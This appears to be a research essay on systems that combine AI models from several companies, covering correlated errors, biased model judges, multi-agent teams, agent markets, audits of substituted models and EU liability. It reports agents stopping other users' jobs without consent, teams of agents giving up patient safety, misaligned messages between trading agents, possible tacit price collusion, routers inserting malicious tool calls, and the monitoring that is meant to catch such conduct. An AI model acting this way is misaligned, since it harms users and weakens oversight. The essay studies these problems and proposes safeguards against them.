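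Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much less correlated models' errors are when the models come from different families instead of the same one. They had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and read each verdict from the model's internal numbers. Both models accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time in mixed pairs and 9.8% in same-family pairs. When they read the verdicts another way, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

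*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small experiment, found that the errors of a Google Gemma model and an Alibaba Qwen model resembled each other more than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Adding a second checker helped most when one model tended to withhold a verdict and the other tended to give one, regardless of which company had made them.

There is at least one clear exception to the general trend of stronger models making more similar errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models tested, correlated at only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of a group of weaker models correlated at about 0.90. An intermediary would therefore do better to measure the overlap in errors on its own work than to assume it.

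Models can grow more similar and still make fewer shared mistakes in total. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis, assumes that progress removes each model's individual errors faster than the common ones. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, while the share of its errors that rival models also make rises from 40% to 80%. Shared errors then fall from 8% of all answers to 1.6%. The customer is better off, but a second opinion catches a much smaller share of the remaining errors. If rival models converge in this way, a pool of them comes to resemble one model with several owners. The pool still helps when a supplier withdraws, but it does little to catch mistakes that all the models make.

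### What a panel of models is worth

Companies and researchers often have several models mark the same answer and take a vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and the majority label counted as correct.

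A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between k judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli calculated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two related tests it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Giving better judges more weight hardly helped.

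Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, applied the same measure to 32 judges and still found only about two effective votes. In panels of five or seven judges, they raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points by replacing at most two of the strongest models with lower-ranked but less similar ones. An intermediary that simply buys the top few models may therefore be paying several times for the same answer.

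Testing models on sentences that people disagree about is unusual, but a benchmark with definite answers gave a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote often produced a clear majority for a wrong answer.

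These results count against voting more than against orchestration, because in orchestration a worker can read the attempts and resolve disagreements. But there is no disagreement to resolve if all the attempts contain the same error.

### Models that favour their own family

An orchestrator chooses worker models and judges their answers, and favouritism towards its own model family could bias both. This favouritism is hard to measure because a judge that often picks its own family's answers may be picking the better ones.

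In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Models from four open-weight families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, compared pairs of answers in 9,312 trials, and no model judged its own answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. For Yi, which gave the weakest answers, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Across the four families, support was 3.4 to 8.4 points higher from a same-family judge. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, because Qwen's answers were better.

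Much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family seems to come from familiarity. A judge could predict the wording of those answers more easily, and allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The order of the answers caused more error than family did, and swapping the two answers changed the judge's verdict in 55% of cases.

Goel and colleagues found that the bias extends to any model whose mistakes resemble the judge's. In their tests of nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

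Hiding the models' names barely reduces their preference for familiar text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that in a medical test, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Uno-Orchestra's shuffled labels should therefore prevent favoritism based on a model's brand, but not favoritism based on writing style.

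The size of the effect varies a good deal. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that five of six judges preferred their own answers, with Claude Haiku 4.5 close to neutral. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three model families for favouritism towards their own family and found none.

More direct evidence about orchestrators comes from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which gave them a choice of workers from several model families. The share of tasks that went to the worker from the orchestrator's own family was about 20 percentage points above an even split. Some of this gap may reflect ability, since the figure does not adjust for how good each worker was. But if one laboratory's models do most of the planning in commercial products, even a moderate preference would send that laboratory more work than its workers' quality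 justifies. This could concentrate the market, which mixed systems were supposed to open up.

Training can counteract this, because Fugu lost reward whenever favouring a worse worker led to a worse result. But Fugu-Ultra can still have a worker judge its own attempt, as Gemini did in the computer-game question. Sakana AI has not published a test of how often this goes wrong.

### When nobody in the team is responsible

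Most experiments on teams of agents use copies of one model. This makes the cause of a failure easier to find, since the members have the same abilities and training, but it leaves out whatever rival companies' models would do differently.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. It repeated the comparison for five Claude models, and each team consisted of copies of one model. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said that a missed case is fatal, treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000.

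No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and the researchers treated the single agent's choice as the standard for the team.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two weaker models. The ranking reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so a small gap on one task is weak evidence of a small gap on another. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the news task, at three points, and the other four models had gaps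 of 12 to 17 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis result mainly to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Programmers who each had one module tested the whole program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those who did were less likely to fix it, because the fault lay outside their assignment. Across the five models, the single agent caught about 24 points more cases than the team. Among runs that were alike in whether anyone tested, noticed and tried to fix the problem, the difference shrank to about four points. For the news recommender, this explanation held consistently for only one model.

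Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, reviews by colleagues or the manager, reviews focused on safety, and telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole. The most effective approach was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The same combination was also the most effective in a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals.

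The evidence has two weaknesses. The lower safety scores came from tasks with two goals that could not both be met, and ordinary jobs may not force such a choice. A Claude model also read the transcripts and decided which agents had ignored or fixed a problem, so the judge and the subjects came from the same model family. However, the number of sepsis cases caught does not depend on any judge.

Safety test results for individual models may not hold when those models are combined. Each worker in a mixed system also sees only part of the job, which seems to be what caused the trouble. It is unknown whether using rivals' models makes this better or worse. A model from another company might object to something that copies of Claude would all let pass, or it might interpret its assignment even more narrowly.

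### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

The nine agents in the sepsis experiment shared a goal, but in a large ecosystem, agents would often work for people who want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated this in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. Either a single agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could or could not message the other agents.

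The users shared a computing budget, a queue for adding software changes to a release, a fully booked clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table shows two Claude models' results in the first three settings as percentages of the best possible outcome. The teams could send messages.

| Setting | Opus 5: one agent per user | Opus 5: one shared agent | Sonnet 5: one agent per user | Sonnet 5: one shared agent |
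|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user in each scenario had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Paliskara and colleagues also tested two GPT-5.6 models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max in some of the settings. They report every result separately for each model, so each team appears to have been made up of copies of one model here too.

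The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, agents in larger teams often did nothing. When the team grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. If companies' models differ this much in behaviour, one company's agents could regularly override another's in a mixed team, and tests on copies of a single model would miss such conflicts.

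With group orders, messages nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent read the special request before ordering in only about half to two thirds of cases. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other (81% against 70% in the runs that allow the comparison). They could still leave notes in patients' records, which may have been enough.

Simple fixes helped a great deal. A rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers only reran them. Three plain instructions to clinic agents, such as not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the scores of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's. Much of the gap was therefore due to poor procedure rather than a limit on what separate agents can do.

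These results support having one coordinator for each shared resource, but give much weaker support for having one AI company. The shared agent saw every request and could act on all of them, and an orchestrator that uses rivals' models could do the same. People also have reasons to want their own agent. A shared agent that maximises the total may sacrifice one user's job for another's, and competing businesses would be unlikely to share their plans with it.

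### Agents that buy and sell

Markets are the usual way for separate owners to coordinate, and the patchwork hypothesis depends on agents being able to use them. To study this, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace*. Assistant agents shopped for customers, and service agents represented invented restaurants and building contractors. Agents could search, send and receive messages, propose orders and pay. The assistant agents did not know at the start which businesses could meet a request or at what price, and the service agents did not know the customers' budgets.

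The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search function showed them the right businesses. Results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may compare more offers before accepting one.

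A later simulation put agents from several providers into the same market and tracked their emails over a long period. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that an agent was more likely to send a message classed as misaligned when its stock was low or when the other side had recently sent one. Whether buyer and seller used the same provider's models made no clear difference, but when a GPT model labelled the messages, agents misbehaved more towards partners from their own provider.

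### Expectations for a large ecosystem

Small experiments like these are the main evidence about what would happen if millions of agents from many companies interacted every day. Some predictions are based on measurements or simulations, and others only on argument.

Herding has the best support. Kim and colleagues had language models rank real résumés, then used the rankings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview from any of them. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. All the firms were filling the same job, so some applicants may have been unqualified, in which case the 20% overstates the harm done by similar models.

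Shared information can have the same effect. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents running on the same model chose between two options, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. When the researchers gave them a common record of past successes, all nine chose the larger option in all 12 runs. They completed six jobs and left the smaller option's two places empty. Without the record, they completed only two to four jobs.

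A router with millions of users is also a shared source of information. If it rates one model best at contracts, it may send everyone's contracts to that model, and a flaw in the model then affects all of them. This is an argument by analogy, since no published experiment has tested it on a commercial router. Competing routers would spread the risk only to the extent that they pick different models.

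Agents may also copy one another directly. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often a model gave in to an incorrect majority. The rate rose from 13.3% to 16.7% when the majority belonged to the model's own group. It rose by nearly as much when the group was a model family, but that increase could be due to chance.

Errors can also travel down a chain of workers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports measurements in which mistakes earlier in a conversation led models to wrong answers on questions they had answered confidently without them. Sakana AI's orchestration collapse, in which later workers repeat the first one's approach, is a related problem. A simple calculation indicates what is at stake. Suppose each worker in a chain spoils a correct result 5% of the time and repairs a wrong one with probability r. If e is the chance that the result is wrong before a worker receives it, the chance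 afterwards is:

e′ = e(1 − r) + 0.05(1 − e)

After ten steps, the result is wrong 40% of the time if workers never repair inherited errors, 19% if they repair a fifth of them, and 9% if they repair half. Workers from different companies should repair a larger share of inherited errors than copies of one model would, but this benefit shrinks as their blind spots overlap more. The calculation is only an argument, and nobody has measured the repair rate in long chains that mix companies' models.

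Model makers already compete on price, as the price cuts of mid-2026 showed. Competition between sellers' agents is less certain. Economists usually assume that buyers compare offers, but the buyers in Microsoft's simulation mostly took the first one. A seller facing such buyers gains more from replying faster than from lowering its price.

Sellers' agents might also learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose n sellers share a profit of 1 in every round while all of them charge a high price. One that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once, and a price war then leaves everyone with nothing. If a profit in the next round is worth δ times as much as one now, keeping the high price pays when:

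δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain high prices, two sellers need a δ (the weight each gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's) of at least 0.5, and ten sellers need at least 0.9. Agents that can change their prices every minute hardly need to discount the next round, so they could sustain high prices even in markets with many sellers. This is standard economic theory, which assumes that each agent notices price cuts and responds to them.

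The experimental support is indirect. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which two agents colluded. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran about 4,400 small simulated societies on OpenAI and Claude models, using arbitrary group labels and a game of sharing points. Agents favoured their own group after watching its members favour each other, but the favouritism almost disappeared when they saw members treat everyone equally. An agent that copies the conduct it observes could learn from its competitors either to avoid price cuts or to undercut them. If agents learned to avoid price cuts, customers would face something close to a single seller, even though several companies owned the agents and several laboratories had built the models. This possibility is one argument for setting market rules for agents.

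## Who can check which model answered, and who is responsible

Rules for a market of agents work only if someone can find out which model made a decision and which company ran it. Customers of a mixed system often lack this information, sometimes because the intermediary withholds it.

### One interface and a hidden pool

Fugu's customers send every request to one address. Sakana AI reports the tokens and cost of each request, but not which workers received it or what Fugu told them to do. The company calls the withheld information proprietary and says it is "not exposed by design". Customers of plain Fugu can exclude models from the pool, for example to meet privacy rules, but Fugu Ultra and Fugu Max have fixed pools.

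The price of plain Fugu currently depends on the models involved, so the bill gives a small clue about which ones were used. From 5 January 2027, the price will be the same whichever models Fugu uses.

An essay titled *Fugu* compares the system to a manager. Nobody can fully reconstruct why a manager chose one employee over another, and the same is true of a trained orchestrator. But most firms record who did a job and what it cost. Fugu's software also has to track its workers and their subtasks to run, so hiding that record is a business decision that Sakana AI could reverse.

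Customers also can't tell which companies receive their data. In its privacy policy of July 2026, Sakana AI (2026) lists "providers of the underlying infrastructure" among the recipients without naming any, and says data may go to Japan and the United States.

Some intermediaries are more open. OpenRouter discloses where it sends requests, and Perplexity lets users choose the model for each part of a job. When an intermediary hides which models it uses, outsiders also can't test the patchwork hypothesis, because they can't compare the combined system with the best single model in it.

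### How audits look for a substituted model

Many services name the model they sell, and an auditor can test that claim. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat it as a statistical question of whether the service's answers follow the same probability distribution as the named model's. They found weaknesses in every test that uses only the text of the answers.

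Asking a model for its name doesn't reliably show which model answered, because the provider can secretly instruct it to give a different one. Standard benchmarks fail if the provider recognises the questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Trained classifiers can usually tell different companies' models apart by their style. But when Cai and colleagues tested whether classifiers could distinguish models from compressed copies, which are cheaper to run, the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

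A more general test, called model equality testing, measures how much the answers overlap. Let a and a′ be two answers from the genuine model, b and b′ two answers from the service, and k the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The difference between the two sources is:

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

E means the average over many pairs. Suppose two genuine answers share 30 tokens on average, two answers from the service also share 30, and a genuine answer and one from the service share only 24. Then D is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. If both sources used the same model, D would be close to zero. To judge whether chance could explain a D of 12, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often D is at least 12.

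A dishonest provider can defeat this test by substituting only some of the answers. If it replaces a share ρ of them, D falls to ρ² times its full value, so at 20% substitution the 12 in the example becomes 0.48. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the named model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs that model and gives each answer a score:

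z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely the answer's token t is under the named model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the expected value and variance of that measure under the same model. Genuine answers mostly score near zero. Honest providers use different settings, which can shift all the scores together, so the auditor corrects for the shift before counting the answers that score above 3.

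With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a service replaced 10% of its answers with another model's, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the replacements came from the previous version of the same model, the test never caught it. The test also requires the named model's weights, so customers can't use it to check GPT, Claude or Gemini.

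For closed models, an auditor can compare a service's answers with those from the maker's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models cheaply or in countries where the makers don't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They then tested three of them on eight models each, using a fingerprinting method that compares answers to selected questions with those of known models.

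Eleven of the 24 combinations failed. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini, for instance, resembled a small open-weight model from Alibaba. In trials where Zhang and colleagues knew the true model, the method wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain eleven failures.

Individual matches are less certain. Four of the eleven failures matched a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply. The GPT-5 sold by two resellers matched a model with nine billion parameters, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. The fingerprint test may have returned the closest model in its reference set instead of the one running.

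A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee good service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical questions was about 37% through them, compared with 84% through Google.

In November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays, which are services that pass requests on to model makers (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). They requested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and asked factual questions that these models answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

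Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven switched from passing to failing or the reverse. A single audit is therefore weak evidence about next month's service. The test also can't identify a cause, since a changed instruction or a stored answer could produce the same difference as a cheaper model.

All of these audits need a named model to compare against. Sakana AI promises only that the answer comes from Fugu, so it can change the worker models behind an answer without breaking any claim an auditor could test.

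### Intermediaries that read or change requests

An intermediary has to decrypt a request before passing it on. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) lists what the intermediary can then see, including prompts, tool calls, their results and any login credentials. The intermediary can also change the reply. This is more dangerous for an agent than for a person reading the reply, because an agent may carry out an altered instruction before anyone looks at it.

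Some intermediaries have abused their position. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues' measurement of 428 routers, in which nine (about 2%) inserted malicious tool calls and 18 (about 4%) misused credentials that passed through them.

Wu and colleagues confirmed no such insertion in 3,332 responses from the 20 relays they tested. The two results are compatible because their requests were harmless and separate, while an attacker might wait for a long session with valuable credentials. However, four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had switched tools off, and none did in the second. A customer's own software should therefore enforce limits on tools instead of relying on the intermediary to pass them on.

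### What the intermediary gains from its choice of model

When the price is fixed, the intermediary keeps whatever it saves by choosing a cheaper model. From January, plain Fugu will cost $25 per million output tokens for ordinary requests. Sakana AI would keep $5 of that if it paid the worker model's provider $20 for those tokens, and $20 if it paid $5. The customer gains from the cheaper choice only if the answer is just as good and the savings eventually lower the price.

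Gergely's report on Cursor's "Auto" mode documents this incentive. The arrangement isn't dishonest in itself. Customers get a predictable bill and can leave if the answers get worse, but they may not notice a small decline, especially on work they can't easily check.

An intermediary can also earn more by reporting more tokens. Wu and colleagues found five relays that reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At one relay, they confirmed from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens would add 30 cents to each request. The relay may have added long instructions of its own or inflated the count, and the customer can't tell which.

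The evidence that intermediaries favour a partner is much weaker. Sakana AI's Fugu Max includes Nvidia's Nemotron models through a collaboration between the two companies, and Sakana said at launch that it planned to add its own models to the pool. This gives Sakana a motive to favour those models, but it doesn't show that Fugu picks them more often than their quality justifies.

The same is true of routers owned by model makers. SpaceX, for example, would gain by sending Cursor's users to its own Grok models. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested for this favouritism. An auditor could look for it by comparing how often a router picks each model with how well each does on the same requests, but only if the auditor can see which models the router picked. Favouritism may also have no commercial motive behind it. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues, orchestrators gave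 extra work to their own model family.

### One harmful answer under the EU's AI Act

Suppose an employer in Lyon ranks job applicants with a recruitment product. The software firm that sells it built it on another company's orchestrator, which sends foreign diplomas to a worker model from a third company, an AI laboratory. The worker model mistakes a Polish master's degree for a school certificate, and the employer rejects a qualified applicant.

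The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. The employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The Act lists ranking job applicants as a high-risk use, so the employer must follow the system's instructions, have a competent person oversee it and keep its logs. The software firm is the *provider* of the system and has the heaviest duties, including managing risks, testing accuracy, writing technical documentation and building in automatic logging.

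As the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, the laboratory must document the model and tell firms that build on it what the model can and can't do. These duties concern the model in general. The laboratory received only a diploma and an instruction, and may not have known that anyone's job depended on the answer.

The company that runs the orchestrator is harder to classify under the Act. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information the provider needs. If the orchestrator company keeps its routing secret, the software firm can hardly document how its product reads diplomas, and it won't know which model to replace after the mistake. The software firm, which has the most duties, may therefore have very little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

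The Act mainly sets duties and fines, and leaves compensation to other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it mainly covers injuries, damaged property and lost data. The applicant in Lyon would probably have to rely on employment or discrimination law and sue the employer, the only company in the chain that the applicant has dealt with.

It is also unclear whether a trained orchestrator is itself a general-purpose AI model. The Act's definition requires significant generality and competence at a wide range of tasks, regardless of how the company sells the model. Sakana AI announced Fugu as "a single foundation model", and customers can ask it for almost anything. But the trained part of plain Fugu only picks a worker. It can't write a letter or solve an equation without workers, so the generality arguably belongs to the whole system. The case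 for calling Fugu-Ultra a general-purpose model is stronger because it writes its plans in ordinary language.

The European Commission's guidelines of 2025 offer a numerical test for companies that modify an existing model. Such a company normally counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The usual estimate of training computing is:

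operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

According to the essay *Fugu*, the developers of the Conductor, the research system behind Fugu-Ultra, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and trained it further on two H100 chips. Alibaba had trained that 7.6-billion-parameter model on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 8 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, about 2.7 × 10²³, and two H100 chips running at full speed would need more than four years to reach it. This leaves out the computing that the workers did during training, and the commercial version may have used far more. Still, a small company can evidently build a capable orchestrator while staying well below the threshold.

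If the orchestrator isn't a general-purpose model, its maker is still the provider of an AI system, but the Act's duties to evaluate the most powerful models remain with the laboratories. Each laboratory tests its own model, but none has to test the models working together, so the tests may miss faults that appear only in the combination, such as the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found.

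Fugu is not on sale in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. Sakana AI said at launch, and still said in early December 2026, that this was because it was working towards compliance with "GDPR and EU-specific regulations". It doesn't say which requirements are causing the delay or mention the AI Act by name. A hidden pool of models would be an obvious difficulty under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because a business generally has to approve the subcontractors that process its customers' data.

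US commitments have a similar gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). None of them is mainly a routing business, although SpaceX owns a product that routes requests. The auditors will examine the makers of many worker models, but not Sakana AI, Perplexity or OpenRouter.

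### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues expect a "problem of many hands" in large groups of agents, because so many agents contribute to an outcome that none is clearly responsible for it. They propose four layers of safeguards, each meant to catch what the others miss.

*Market design* sets the rules under which agents trade. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof ledger would record its decisions. An agent taking on high-stakes work would first deposit money, which it would lose if an independent overseer found it negligent. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity became erratic, as they do on stock exchanges. Agents would also pay for harm they cause others, such as filling a shared database with useless text.

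*Baseline agent safety* covers each agent separately. An agent could enter the market only if it resisted manipulation by other agents, worked inside its own sealed environment and stopped when an authorised person told it to. Stopping is harder in a mixed system, because the operator must also stop every subtask the agent has handed to others.

*Monitoring and oversight* is meant to catch problems that the first two layers didn't prevent. Software would map which agents work together and flag clusters whose abilities suddenly grow. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some warning thresholds secret, because agents that know a limit may learn to stay just below it. Independent human overseers would investigate and could intervene.

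*Regulation* adds liability, standards, insurance and limits on how much power one group of agents can hold. The proposal bases liability on company law, under which a firm is responsible for what its employees do together. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents or refuse to cover them.

In the Lyon example, the ledger would show which worker misread the diploma, and a liability rule would determine who pays. A check before market entry might have revealed that this worker reads foreign diplomas badly, and monitoring might have revealed an unusual number of rejected Polish applicants. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures don't exist yet.

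Like panels of models, the layers add protection only if they miss different problems. Several of the proposed checks rely on AI judges and monitors, which could miss the same problems as the agents they check.

Competition also discourages the safeguards. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but buyers will pay extra only if they trust the certificates.

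### Records of which model did what

Prakash's LLM Delegate Protocol, the design tested earlier for its effect on answer quality, would attach a short record to every result. The record names the model and version that produced the result, how confident the model was, and whether anyone checked the work. A separate identity card lists details such as the maker, the country whose law applies and a fingerprint of the weights. With this record, the firm in the Lyon example could find the faulty worker in minutes. But a dishonest service that sells one model under another's name could just as easily falsify the record.

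*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) proposes using a *trusted execution environment* to prevent this. This is a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The processor can also prove to the customer which program is running there. The customer sends a contract with the request, for example "use Claude first, and GPT only if Claude times out". The program blocks any route the contract doesn't allow. Afterwards it signs a record of the route, the token count and the charge, and ties the record to the exact answer.

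In their tests, the protected path added less than half a millisecond to nearly all requests, and a prototype on Amazon's cloud completed 30 live requests. Both results concern simple routing. An orchestrator would also have to run inside the sealed area, which takes much more computing.

The signed record proves that the intermediary called Anthropic's service and asked for Claude, but not that Anthropic ran Claude. To prove that, the laboratory would have to run its model in a sealed environment too. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown this causes, using a small model on one chip. Throughput fell by about 15% with a single request and by less than 3% with 64 at once, so a busy service would lose little. Persuading laboratories to adopt the system may be a bigger obstacle than the slowdown.

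Privacy is a more serious objection than cost. A log detailed enough to explain a mistake has to include the prompts and tool calls, which creates another copy of the applicant's diploma that could leak. Even Wang and Tian's receipts, which leave out the text, reveal some information about each request.

Intermediaries also have a legitimate reason for secrecy. Sakana AI trained Fugu on records of how well each worker did on each question. A full log of Fugu's choices would give a competitor similar training data without the expense of running every worker. The company could still name the workers without disclosing their instructions, or keep full records confidential and show them to an auditor after a complaint. The essay *Fugu* suggests a simpler compromise, giving business customers the logs for their own requests.

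At present, nobody involved in a request sees all of it:

| Party | What it sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The request and the final answer | The workers and their instructions |
| Intermediary | Every instruction and reply | What happens inside a closed model |
| Laboratory | The part sent to its own model | The customer's purpose and the rivals' work |
| Regulator | What the companies hand over | Anything it doesn't know to ask for |

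A central ledger would let one organisation see the whole chain, but it would also hold the secrets of every customer and laboratory in the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful company, or a group of agents, could capture such an institution and switch off the safeguards or use them against others. The danger would be smaller if each company kept its own records, linked by a shared request number, but an investigator would need every company in the chain to cooperate, including direct rivals in different countries.
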